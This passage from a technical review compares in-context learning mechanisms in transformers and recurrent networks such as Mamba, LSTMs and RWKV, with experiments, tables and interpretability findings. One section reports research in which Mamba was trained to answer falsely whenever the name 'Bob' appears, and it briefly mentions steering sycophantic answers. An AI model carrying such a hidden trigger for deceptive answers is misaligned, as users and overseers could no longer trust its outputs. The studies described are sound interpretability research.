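Each language came from a finite automaton, a machine that moves between states and emits a symbol with each move. The automata had 4 to 12 states and up to 18 symbols. Each state allowed one to four moves, all equally likely. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, averaging about 380 symbols in total, and the network had to predict every next symbol. The test automata did not appear in training, so the network had to work out each language's rules from the prompt.

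Akyürek and colleagues compared ten architectures, including the LSTM, RWKV, Mamba and several kinds of linear attention, using between 150 and 40,000 training prompts. They measured how often a network's top choice was a symbol that the language allowed at that point, and how far its predicted probabilities were from the true ones. Transformers did best on both measures. Most of the other networks did worse than a simple program that counted what had followed the last few symbols earlier in the prompt, unless they had a very large training set. On ordinary associative recall, by contrast, every architecture except S4 succeeded after 5,000 training examples. No architecture could learn the languages with a single layer, and only transformers improved steadily with more layers.

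The size of its state is unlikely to explain the LSTM's result. An automaton with 12 states and four moves from each has 48 moves, and specifying each move's symbol and destination takes about 7.6 bits, or roughly 370 bits in total. A network needs more room than this while it is still inferring the language, but a description of the language would easily fit in an LSTM's state.

The transformers did not succeed by reconstructing the automaton either. In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, heads in the second and third layers attended to the previous token. A head in the fifth layer then attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head, after the term for a run of $n$ tokens. It extends the induction head, which matches only one token.

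The transformers' predictions supported this account. Total variation distance measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). By this measure, a 12-layer transformer was 0.21 from a program that counted what had followed the last two symbols, 0.31 from a standard algorithm for inferring automata, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network that received only overall symbol frequencies and the frequencies of what had followed the last one and two symbols. The transformer therefore seems to combine such frequencies in a learned way.

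The researchers also trained small networks to read these frequencies from the hidden layers of each architecture. The frequencies of single symbols were fairly easy to recover from all the architectures. For runs of two or three symbols, the small networks recovered frequencies much better from the transformers, but the transformers had no clear advantage for raw counts.

### Building the lookup into other networks

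If recurrent networks do worse because they lack this lookup, adding it should help them. Akyürek and colleagues added heads that search for exact matches, so the network did not have to learn where to look. For each position $t$, let $M_t$ be the set of earlier positions that came just after a match for the latest $n$ tokens. The head computes

$$y_t = W_1 h_t + W_2\, \frac{1}{|M_t|} \sum_{j \in M_t} h_j ,$$

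where $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. With $n = 1$, this is an idealised induction head. The researchers added the heads to RetNet and to gated linear attention (GLA), a form of linear attention whose forgetting depends on the input. The table gives results on the artificial languages after 2,500 training prompts.

| Model | Accuracy (percent) | Distance from true probabilities |
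|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 80.0 | 0.392 |
| RetNet, matching 1 token | 81.4 | 0.310 |
| RetNet, matching 1 and 2 tokens | 92.5 | 0.229 |
| RetNet, matching 1, 2 and 3 tokens | 94.0 | 0.217 |
| GLA | 52.6 | 0.624 |
| GLA, matching 1 token | 81.9 | 0.302 |
| GLA, matching 1 and 2 tokens | 92.9 | 0.211 |
| GLA, matching 1, 2 and 3 tokens | 94.6 | 0.207 |
| Transformer | 92.6 | 0.203 |

With two-token matches, both models about equalled the transformer. This is good evidence that lookup was the main thing they lacked on this task.

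The heads also improved predictions of ordinary text. Akyürek and colleagues trained models of 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, replacing two layers in each with groups of three heads. Perplexity fell by 6.7 percent for a transformer of Meta's Llama design (from 16.96 to 15.82), by 4.2 percent for RetNet (from 16.55 to 15.86) and by 2.6 percent for GLA (from 15.65 to 15.24). With heads that matched only single tokens, GLA's perplexity fell by just 0.7 percent. The researchers did not add the heads to an LSTM.

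The transformer gained the most from the added heads, even though it could already look up earlier tokens. At this size and with this much training, it had apparently not learned to do so as well as it could. Before any heads were added, RetNet and GLA both had lower perplexity than the transformer, which suggests that the heads do more than repair a weakness of recurrent networks. The heads also give a recurrent network a memory that grows with the text, because they need an index of earlier token runs and what followed them.

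### Prompting a recurrent network to compute any function

Petrov and colleagues proved in 2024 that recurrent networks, including LSTMs and state-space models, can be prompted to approximate any function. One network with fixed weights could therefore perform many computations, depending on its input. This result is compatible with the limits on copying and retrieval because it concerns a different demand on memory.

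Approximating a function to a given accuracy can take far less information than storing an arbitrarily long text. Consider functions that take a number between 0 and 1, return another number in that range and never have a slope steeper than 1. Such a function can be described with an error of at most 0.1 by dividing the input range into ten parts and giving one of ten values for each, which takes about 33 bits. An error of at most 0.01 takes a hundred parts with a hundred possible values each, or about 664 bits. Higher accuracy requires a larger state, but for any chosen accuracy, some fixed size is enough. Copying random text requires a larger state as the text gets longer, because each additional token adds information that the network must store.

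The amount of memory needed also depends on the order of the prompt. If the input number comes before the description of the function, the network only needs to remember that number and use the matching part of the description when it arrives. It can ignore the rest, so even a long description needs little memory. For the same reason, Jelassi and colleagues' lookup task became easy for recurrent networks when the key came first.

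The proof concerns what suitable weights could do, and leaves open whether training would find them.

### Estimating, pairing and looking up

The counting argument assumes that each number in the state has a limited number of bits. Arda and colleagues instead allowed numbers of unlimited precision and asked how wide each architecture must be to make good predictions from noisy data. In their problem, an answer $y_s$ arrives at each step, with

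$$y_s = x_{\rho(s)}^\top \theta + \epsilon_s .$$

The hidden vector $\theta$ stays the same throughout a sequence, $\epsilon_s$ is noise, and $\rho(s)$ indicates which input produced the answer. The inputs, the hidden vector and the noise are independent and normally distributed. At each step, the network predicts the next answer. Its regret is its total squared error over $T$ steps minus that of the best possible predictor. The average avoidable error per step stays constant if regret grows in proportion to $T$, but shrinks towards zero if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

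When each input arrives with its own answer, the network only has to maintain an estimate of $\theta$. Arda and colleagues compared one layer of linear attention with one layer of a state-space model whose forgetting rate is fixed. In both, the weight of an example depends only on how long ago it occurred. The best linear attention layer gives equal weight to every example in a limited window, while the best state-space layer gives exponentially less weight to older examples.

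Suppose $\theta$ has one component and every variance is 1. Over 10,000 steps, the state-space layer has a regret of about 173, the lowest possible with weights of this kind. Linear attention has a regret of about 200, with a window of only about 300 steps. A window covering all 10,000 steps would do worse, because each example would need a weight of about one ten-thousandth, which would keep the estimate close to zero for most of the early steps. Full-scale transformers and state-space models do not have this limitation, since normalisation and additional layers let both do better.

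Trained models nevertheless showed the same tendencies. The researchers compared single layers of a Llama-type transformer and Mamba-2 on two estimation problems. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret when the best predictor weighted all past observations equally. The transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's regret when the best weights decayed exponentially with age. Starting each model from parameters that favoured the pattern it had handled worse largely closed both gaps. Both architectures could therefore represent either pattern, but training from random parameters led them towards different ones.

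When each answer arrives $K$ steps after its input, the network must first pair the two. A single state-space layer can do this with a convolution that covers $K+1$ steps, and then keep its estimate in the recurrent state. Attention needs two layers. It also needs a window that grows at least like $\sqrt{T}$, because it uses its record of past tokens both to find the input and to average the evidence. If the delay is short compared with $\sqrt{T}$, the state-space model reaches the same rate of regret with less memory.

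Arda and colleagues tested this with a task in which feedback on each choice arrived 16 steps late. They scored the models on a scale where 0 matched a predictor that ignored the past and 1 matched the best possible predictor. As the theory predicts, single-layer Mamba-2 models scored little above 0 until their convolution covered 17 steps. Among the models that scored above 0.8, the smallest transformer memory was 5.2 times the size of the smallest Mamba-2 memory.

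Softmax attention has the advantage when the network must find an input by its content. In this version, every input carries one of $R$ keys, and each answer belongs to the most recent earlier input with the same key. The delay between an input and its answer varies, so a convolution of fixed length cannot pair them. Small matching errors matter little for estimating $\theta$ because they average out over many examples, but the next prediction depends on one particular earlier input, which the network must retrieve precisely.

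Softmax attention can do this with a width that grows like $\log R$. The state-space models covered by the proof need a state that grows almost in proportion to $R$, because they must keep the possible inputs separate until one of them is needed. Attention therefore has an exponential advantage in width, but it does not save exponentially on memory, because it still stores a record of more than $R$ past tokens. The softmax is essential, since linear attention with fixed depth fails at any width.

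Two-layer models followed the same pattern. With 32 keys, both the transformer and Mamba-2 did well. The transformer fell far below the best possible predictor without its softmax, and so did Mamba-2 with a fixed rate of forgetting and no nonlinear parts in its write step. The researchers then varied the number of keys from 8 to 128 and measured the smallest width that scored 0.8. This width stayed between 10 and 24 for the transformer but rose rapidly for Mamba-2.

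The proof of the width advantage allows input-dependent gates, and even the delta rule, but only in the first layer of the state-space model. Mamba-2 has input-dependent gates in every layer, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments. The proof doesn't cover LSTMs, because their gates also depend on the previous output.

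## What has been found inside trained recurrent models

The size of a recurrent network's state limits what the network can do with its context. To find out how trained networks use that state, several groups between 2024 and 2026 changed values inside Mamba and similar models as they ran. They found that these models often look up information in two steps, as transformers do with induction heads, but with different parts and less precision.

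### Rewriting the state update as attention

Because a state-space model's update is linear, researchers can calculate how much each earlier token contributes to a layer's current output. For the Mamba-2 update, $H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \tilde{x}_t b_t^\top$ with output $y_t = H_t c_t$, starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{t,s}\, \tilde{x}_s, \qquad w_{t,s} = \left(a_{s+1} a_{s+2} \cdots a_t\right)\left(b_s^\top c_t\right).$$

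This has the form of attention, with $c_t$ as the query, $b_s$ as the key and $\tilde{x}_s$ as the value. The weights $w_{t,s}$ make up an implicit attention matrix. The model doesn't need this matrix to generate text, but researchers can calculate it, plot it and block parts of it. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these do not pass through a softmax, and the factors $a$ reduce the weight of older tokens.

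*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) attributes this connection to two 2024 papers, one by Ali and colleagues and one by Dao and Gu. In the original Mamba, each channel (a component of the layer's internal vector) has its own matrix, so a layer behaves like thousands of very small attention heads. Mamba-2 has fewer, larger heads.

An LSTM's cell state can also be written as a sum over past tokens:

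$$c_t = \sum_{s \le t} \left(f_{s+1} \odot \cdots \odot f_t\right) \odot i_s \odot z_s .$$

But the gates and the new content $z_s$ all depend on the previous output $h_{s-1}$, so changing one early token changes every later term, and the sum doesn't separate the tokens' contributions. In a Mamba layer, changing the input at one position directly alters the keys, values and gates only at that position and the next few, which the layer's short convolution covers.

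Fixed-point analysis is an alternative for nonlinear networks. The researcher holds the input constant at some $x$ and searches for a state $h^*$ that the update $f$ leaves unchanged, $h^* = f(h^*, x)$. A small deviation $\delta$ from $h^*$ evolves approximately as $\delta_{t+1} = J\delta_t$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state, evaluated at $h^*$. The network retains information in directions that $J$ multiplies by about 1 and loses it in directions that $J$ shrinks. The approximation holds only for small deviations and a constant input, but in a prompt the input changes at every token.

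### Where keys and values are joined

A large implicit attention weight doesn't prove that the network relies on a token, so researchers also need to intervene on the network. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, using small networks trained on associative recall. (This is Aryaman Arora, not the Simran Arora of *Zoology*.) Given the prompt "K 4 M 7 R 2 M", for example, the network must answer 7, which followed the earlier M.

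The researchers first replaced the relevant key, here the earlier M, which stopped the networks from giving the correct answer. They then reran the altered prompt, but at one position they restored the vector that the second layer had received in the original run. If restoring the vector at the value 7 makes the network answer correctly again, the first layer must have combined the key with the value, as a previous-token head does in a transformer. If restoring it at the final M has this effect, the first layer must already have retrieved the answer.

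The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for networks of width 256. Each prompt had 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet uses linear attention with the delta rule.

| Model | Original prompt | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final query |
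|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The transformer and Based attach the key to the value in one layer and do the lookup in the next. Mamba and DeltaNet seem to do both steps in the first layer.

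Vectors passed between layers can't show what happens within a layer, so Arora and colleagues repeated the test on the output of Mamba's short convolution. Restoring that output at the next key, R in the example, recovered the answer in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a meaningful degree. The convolution covers four tokens, so at R it can combine M and 7 and pass both to the state, which supplies the 7 when M appears again. Mamba therefore also joins the pair before looking it up, but does both within a single layer. Arora and colleagues count this as induction, although their tests between layers had suggested otherwise.

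Mamba needed a convolution to learn this task. It failed without one or with one that covered only the current token, and succeeded with one that covered two tokens. The one-layer Mamba of Bondaschi and colleagues needed a convolution to count transitions for a similar reason. A two-token convolution can't reach from M to R, so those models probably join the pair at the value instead.

A fixed convolution should be less useful when the distance between key and value varies. For example, in a text about who ordered which dish, any number of words may separate the name from the dish. Arora and colleagues simulated this with strings from an artificial grammar in which related symbols could be several tokens apart. Mamba matched or outperformed every other architecture at every width. Even without the convolution, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 93.4 percent at width 256,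 compared with 92.2 percent for Based.

Mamba without the convolution also solved this task differently. Restoring the vector at the value now recovered most of the answer, so the first layer's recurrent state had carried the key to the value, and the second layer had done the lookup. A recurrent update can therefore do what a previous-token head does. It isn't clear why Mamba learned this method here but not in ordinary associative recall. The tasks differed in both vocabulary size (20 symbols against 8,192) and the distance between key and value.

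### Finding a name in a pre-trained Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 370-million-parameter model trained on ordinary text. In their main task, the prompt introduces three friends and then describes two of them giving something to someone. The correct continuation is the third friend's name, which the model produced about 96 percent of the time.

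To find the layers responsible for predicting the right name, researchers replaced each layer's input at each position with the corresponding values from a prompt with different names. This had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39 of the model's 48. Removing the output of either layer also greatly reduced the probability of the right name.

A layer can be essential even if it only processes each token separately. To find which layers move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso stopped every layer from passing the correct names between positions. They then restored this ability one layer at a time, choosing the most helpful layer each time, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, but layer 0 was in only 18 percent of them. Layer 0 therefore seems mainly to prepare each token separately, while layer 39 moves information about the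 names.

Layer 39's convolution shifts each name forward by one position before the state stores it. Researchers established this by replacing the convolution's inputs separately for each relative position. The small Mamba models trained on associative recall used a similar shift to join keys to values. The shift's purpose in the names task is unknown, but it may let the state store a name together with its surroundings.

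Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also make the model give a different name by using its average activations for each name to change the values that entered layer 39's state. The model represented a name differently at its first and second mentions, which may help it determine which friend has been mentioned only once.

### Gather and aggregate heads

Bick and colleagues found a two-step lookup, which they call gather-and-aggregate, in larger language models. They studied it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the model answers with a letter from A to D. Besides identifying the right answer, the model has to retrieve its letter from the prompt.

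To separate the two requirements, the researchers removed layers from the end of each model one by one. Scores on tests that do not ask for a letter declined gradually, while the MMLU score stayed fairly stable until removing a single layer made it collapse. In the smallest model that still did well, the last two layers were both critical.

In the first of these layers, a gather head collects information from each answer option at the option's last token, usually a line break. In the next layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads these summaries and gives the most weight to the correct option. The gather head works much like a previous-token head, but it collects a whole phrase instead of a single token.

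The table gives MMLU scores in percent for the shortened models. Bick and colleagues disabled everything in the last two layers except the heads they had identified. Llamba is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama 3.1.

| Model | Both kinds of head | Aggregate only | Gather only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba 8B | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
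| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Llama needed only one head of each kind. Llamba needed one gather head and two aggregate heads, and Falcon-Mamba used four of the 8,192 channels in each layer. Scores on the other tests hardly changed.

Losing either kind of head reduced Llama to close to chance, which is 25 percent. The two Mamba-based models stayed 11 to 17 percentage points above chance with only one kind of head, so other parts of these models must do some of the same work. Bick and colleagues nevertheless describe every model as falling to near-random performance.

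The researchers also tested the two-step description by letting gather heads read only within their own answer option and aggregate heads read only the summary tokens. The models kept their accuracy under these restrictions, which is good evidence for the description. The implicit attention matrix made this test possible in the Mamba-based models.

The same matrix shows how these models differ from transformers. These models' gather heads also read tokens outside the answer option, and their aggregate heads also read tokens next to the summaries. This is partly because they lack a softmax, which would concentrate the weight on the best match. If the right token has a weight of 1 and 99 others have 0.05 each, the others together carry almost five times as much weight.

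Falcon-Mamba is stronger evidence than Llamba that recurrent models develop gather and aggregate heads on their own. Llamba was trained to imitate the transformer Llama and has these heads in the same layers, so it may have learned them from Llama. Falcon-Mamba's are in two adjacent layers near the middle of the network.

Bick and colleagues concluded that transformers and Mamba retrieve information by the same mechanism, while Arora and colleagues emphasised the differences between them. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Arora and colleagues' use of networks with at most three layers, trained on artificial tasks. Both groups still found that Mamba first combines nearby tokens and then looks up the result. In the small networks both steps usually happen in one layer, while in Falcon-Mamba they happen in two.

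### How many heads or channels retrieval needs

A shortened model may depend more on a few heads than the complete model does, because it has lost alternative routes. Bick and colleagues therefore also tested complete models. They ranked the heads by how much disabling each one reduced accuracy at looking up an entry in a 20-item dictionary, then disabled the top-ranked heads together. They disabled only attention heads in Zamba2, a hybrid model. The table gives the resulting MMLU scores.

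| Model | None disabled | 10 disabled | 20 disabled | 30 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| Llamba 3B | 52.5 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
| Llamba 8B | 60.7 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| Zamba2 7B | 65.1 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 54.0 |

Bick and colleagues interpret Llamba 8B's slow decline as a sign that recurrent models spread retrieval over many weaker heads. The smaller Llamba fits this interpretation less well, since it lost almost 10 points when the first ten heads were disabled and little after that. The heads also mattered more to Llamba 8B than its MMLU score indicates. Disabling 30 of them raised its perplexity from 4.09 to 7.44 on LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage.

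The ranking of heads also depends on small details of the prompt. When the dictionary question ended without a space, individual heads had clear effects with dictionaries of 20 to 30 entries. With a space at the end, similar effects appeared only with much longer dictionaries. Bick and colleagues suspect that the space makes the model spread the work over more heads.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied simple copying. They repeated one token several times among random tokens, ended the prompt with that same token, and measured the probability the model gave to each token that had followed it earlier. Four transformers and three recurrent models all favoured these tokens over neighbouring tokens. In 13 of 16 comparisons in the transformers, disabling induction heads reduced this preference more than disabling random heads did.

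Mamba has no induction heads to disable, so Bajaj and colleagues scored each channel by how strongly it influenced the correct prediction:

$$s_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,u_c\, \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial u_c}\right|\,\right].$$

Here $u_c$ is the channel's output and $y$ is the token that should follow. They then disabled either the highest-scoring channels or the same number of random ones. Each cell of the table gives two percentage falls in the probability of copying, the first with the highest-scoring channels disabled and the second with random channels disabled. A negative number means copying became more likely.

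| Model | 1% of channels | 5% of channels | 10% of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 68 / −92 | 98 / 6 | 94 / 58 |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | 11 / 36 | 93 / 11 | 90 / 39 |
| RecurrentGemma 9B | −17 / 10 | 68 / 43 | 97 / 59 |

The selected channels mattered more than random ones in all three models at 5 and 10 percent, but only in the smallest model at 1 percent. The result for RecurrentGemma is harder to interpret because its local attention layers may do some of the copying.

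These channels are weaker evidence of a copying mechanism than induction heads are. Researchers identify an induction head by what it attends to, whereas this score selects any channel that strongly affects the right answer, whatever the channel does. Bajaj and colleagues therefore claim only that the channels and induction heads contribute to the same behaviour, not that they are equivalent.

In a second experiment, they hid five short sequences among random tokens. All five had the same middle token, so the model had to use the token before it to choose the right continuation. The two Mamba models were less reliable than the others, particularly when the target sequence was near the end of the prompt. The fading of old information cannot explain this, because the latest sequence should have faded least. Disabling high-scoring channels also made the smaller Mamba model worse at this task.

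### Replacing recurrent heads with attention

Disabling a head shows whether a model depends on it, but not whether attention would do the same job better. Bick and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of a recurrent model with attention. To build the recurrent model, they trained a separate Mamba-2 layer to imitate each layer of Llama 3.1, then assembled the layers without training them together. This model scored 64 percent on the tests that do not require answering with a letter, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 percent on MMLU, which does, against Llama's 67.

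Restoring Llama's original layers one at a time usually made little difference or lowered the MMLU score, but restoring layer 17, which contains the main aggregate heads, raised it from 33 to 50 percent. Restoring only one of that layer's attention heads raised the score to 44 percent. Restoring two raised it to 50 percent, which closed half of the gap on MMLU.

Llamba 8B, a complete recurrent model trained to imitate the same transformer, scored 60.7 percent on the task without attention. Much of the assembled model's deficit may therefore be because its layers were never trained together.

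In hybrid models, the attention layers seem to learn to do the aggregation during ordinary training. In Zamba2 7B, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from reading earlier tokens at the last position in the prompt. The MMLU score fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while the average on the other tests stayed at about 70. The intact recurrent layers could not make up for the loss. Bick and colleagues therefore recommend placing a hybrid's few attention layers near the middle of the network, where these heads usually form.

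### Using transformer tools on recurrent models

Many methods for studying transformers carried over to recurrent models with few changes. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three of them on Mamba and RWKV, including steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is the average activation for answers that show the behaviour minus the average for answers that don't.

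Steering worked in the recurrent models, though it affected some behaviours less than it did in transformers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Some behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear, changed little in either model.

Paulo and colleagues also steered RWKV's recurrent state directly. They took the state after an instruction to use French and subtracted the state after an instruction to write in English. They then added half of this difference to the state just before the model answered an English request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French. This suggests that the state stores an instruction in a form that simple addition can change. Steering both the activations and the state had only slightly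 more effect than steering either one alone, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

Another method, the tuned lens, converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. These predictions improved from layer to layer, as they do in transformers. The third method was to train probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to answer questions falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. When the model gave false answers, probes trained on prompts without "Bob" could still recover the correct ones from its activations.

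Methods for studying stored facts in transformers also worked on Mamba. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, inserted new facts into the model by making small changes to its weights at specific locations. They concluded that the two architectures recall facts in similar ways. This is evidence about in-weights learning, and a model could store facts as a transformer does but handle its context differently.

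Methods that act on attention needed more adaptation for Mamba, which has no explicit attention weights. Researchers can stop a transformer from moving information between two positions by blocking its attention weights, and Sharma and colleagues adapted this technique for Mamba. Information in Mamba can also move between tokens by two routes, the convolution and the state, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had to account for both. Automatic tools that search for the important connections between a model's parts worked on Mamba and found relatively few for the names task.

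The same tools may not work on an LSTM. The tuned lens, for example, relies on each layer adding its output to a running total that later layers read. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all have this structure, but a standard stacked LSTM does not, because each layer passes on only its own output.

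## Why mechanistic accounts began with attention

Researchers studied the internals of recurrent networks that learn in context before anyone had described an induction head. In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues compared the whole states of meta-trained LSTMs with those of Bayesian programs, but did not trace how particular parts of an LSTM produced its state. That kind of tracing came from work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described groups of connected neurons, called circuits, that detect curves and dog heads in the image network InceptionV1. When Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to text in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, they knew of no comparable project for language models. They chose to study transformers and concentrated on attention.

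The researchers' reasons explain why they focused on attention, but not whether that was a good choice, since a convenient starting point can still lead to wrong conclusions.

### The researchers' reasons

The language models in wide use were transformers. Elhage and colleagues pointed to GPT-3, LaMDA and similar systems, whose developers and users were still discovering new abilities, some harmful, years after training. They hoped that reverse engineering would reveal the harmful ones sooner. Olsson and colleagues gave the same motive a few months later and named frontier language models as their eventual target. Lee and colleagues, who compared thirteen architectures, called the focus on attention "understandable given the success of transformers".

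Attention also records where information comes from. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic action as moving information from one position to another, and the head's attention weights show which positions it reads. An LSTM has no such record because its state mixes information from all earlier tokens in the same set of numbers.

A third reason was mathematical. In a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, the scores for the next token are a sum of separate paths from input to output. Leaving out normalisation, they are

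$$\text{scores}_t = W_U W_E\, e_t + \sum_{h}\sum_{s \le t} a^{h}_{t,s}\; W_U W_O^{h} W_V^{h} W_E\, e_s .$$

The vector $e_s$ marks which token is at position $s$. The matrix $W_E$ turns it into the model's internal vector, $W_U$ turns an internal vector into scores for every possible next token, and $h$ runs over the heads. The term on the left depends only on the current token, so it can encode that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but can't use anything earlier. Each remaining term gives one head's contribution from one earlier token. Researchers can multiply the matrices in that term to see which tokens it makes more likely. A second layer adds paths through pairs of heads, including the induction circuit.

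This expansion works because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Elhage and colleagues trace that idea to highway networks and LSTMs, but they consider the completely linear version in transformers very unusual. An LSTM can't be expanded in a similar way because its feedback is nonlinear.

Finally, in-context learning in transformers is strong and appears suddenly. Olsson and colleagues called this phase change an "ideal starting point" for connecting circuits with the course of training. It occurs in small models, takes up only about 1 to 2 percent of a large model's training, and involves an ability that already interested many researchers. Lee and colleagues later saw abrupt improvement in most of the architectures they studied, which makes it a weaker reason for preferring transformers.

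Convenience played a role in Olsson and colleagues' decision to ask whether induction heads drive in-context learning. One of the main reasons they gave was that "we can understand them".

### The case for starting with transformers

The argument that this was a sound strategy has three steps:

1. Reverse engineering is slow and easy to get wrong, so researchers should begin where they can identify the parts and check their claims.
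2. They should prefer a case that matters in practice, so that the results are useful even if they apply to nothing else.
3. They should then test the account on larger models and other architectures.

Elhage and colleagues followed this order within the transformer family. They started with models that had at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, while GPT-3 had 96 of each. They aimed to find simple patterns that they could later look for in larger models.

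A first case can teach more about others if different networks learn the same features and circuits, a hypothesis called universality. Olah and colleagues proposed it as one of three "deliberately speculative" claims, intended both to describe networks and to guide how researchers study them. They compared their claims to the three with which Theodor Schwann helped found cell theory in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern form, but his claim about how cells originate was badly wrong.

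Olsson and colleagues quote an analogy about universality from the Circuits thread, the series of articles that *Zoom In* introduced. If every animal species had a completely unrelated anatomy, biologists would have little reason to study anything but humans and a few domestic animals. Likewise, if universality is mostly false, researchers would need to study "a handful of models of particular societal importance" and hope that these stop changing every year.

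The passage supports beginning with transformers whether or not universality holds. If networks of all kinds learn similar circuits, researchers lose little by studying the easiest ones first. If they don't, the most widely used models, which were transformers, are worth studying for their own sake.

This argument has two gaps. First, the easiest transformers to understand were not the most important ones, so even the second case requires circuits to carry over from two-layer transformers to very large ones. Second, universality may hold among transformers but fail between transformers and LSTMs. In that case, starting with transformers would still be reasonable, but researchers would need to test whether the results apply to LSTMs.

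The evidence for universality is good within the transformer family. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, and Tom Lieberum also found likely induction heads in the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, mostly from the middle layers onwards. But heads that behave alike may use different mechanisms, as the position-shifting method in GPT-2 shows. The similarity is even looser between architectures. Mamba follows the same procedure of joining neighbouring tokens and then looking up the result, but it can use a convolution and a recurrent state where a transformer uses two attention heads.

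### One architecture and the ability in general

An account built on attention heads can't explain in-context learning in general, because networks without attention also learn in context. It may still be a complete explanation of how transformers do it.

As the equation above shows, attention heads are the only route from earlier tokens to the prediction in an attention-only transformer. All in-context learning in such a model must therefore come from them, as Olsson and colleagues note. The new findings were which heads were responsible and what they did. Neither finding implies that a network with another such route needs attention heads for in-context learning.

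Olsson and colleagues list results that seem to conflict with their hypothesis, including the LSTM's lead over transformers on the hidden Markov text of Xie and colleagues. They expect transformers to do better on natural text, with induction heads as a major reason, and suspect that LSTMs are better at simulating hidden Markov models. Later results broadly support this view, although LSTMs do not do well on every hidden Markov task. An LSTM that learns in context would contradict the claim that in-context learning requires induction heads, but Olsson and colleagues made a much weaker claim, about how transformers learn in context.

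A general explanation of in-context learning can't depend on the parts of any one architecture. The Bayesian accounts avoid this and explain what an ideal network would predict. They don't explain how a given network computes its prediction, or why one architecture learns to do so more reliably than another. Those questions require mechanistic work on each architecture, on LSTMs as much as transformers.

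### Readable parts and important parts

Researchers who study the parts of a model they can interpret may overestimate how much those parts matter. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this risk. They left out feed-forward layers, partly because they had "much less success" in understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness of their work. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as its input has dimensions, so their analysis omitted a large share of an ordinary transformer.

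The evidence was also weakest for the largest models, which mattered most. Larger models have more heads to test, and each test takes more computation. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to test every head grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. At that rate, testing their 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 10,000 times as much computation as testing their 13-million-parameter model, and they did not run these tests on the larger one.

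For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relied partly on extrapolation from small ones, whose measurements looked much the same. It argued that if the mechanism were different in large models, some of the measurements should have shown it.

One answer is that the in-context learning score could not detect the difference. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain nearly all their advantage over small ones very early in the context, most of it within the first ten tokens. The score starts from the 50th token, so it excludes this advantage. It also missed the later rise in few-shot accuracy. Although the score showed the event clearly, it was a poor guide to what large models learned afterwards.

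The objection was partly right here, since induction heads explain less of few-shot learning in large models than the 2022 hypothesis proposed. But Olsson and colleagues had warned that their case was stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, when other mechanisms might have taken over. They also stated the hypothesis precisely enough for Yin and Steinhardt to test it by removing heads. The third step of the strategy, testing the first account on harder cases, therefore worked as intended.

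The correction may be incomplete, because the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt found more important are also attention heads. In the small transformers of Gibson and colleagues, feed-forward layers were mainly responsible for recognising a familiar Markov chain, so an analysis limited to heads would have missed much of the method. If large language models recognise tasks in a similar way, their few-shot learning depends partly on feed-forward layers, which Elhage and colleagues found hardest to understand.

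### Attention weights as explanations

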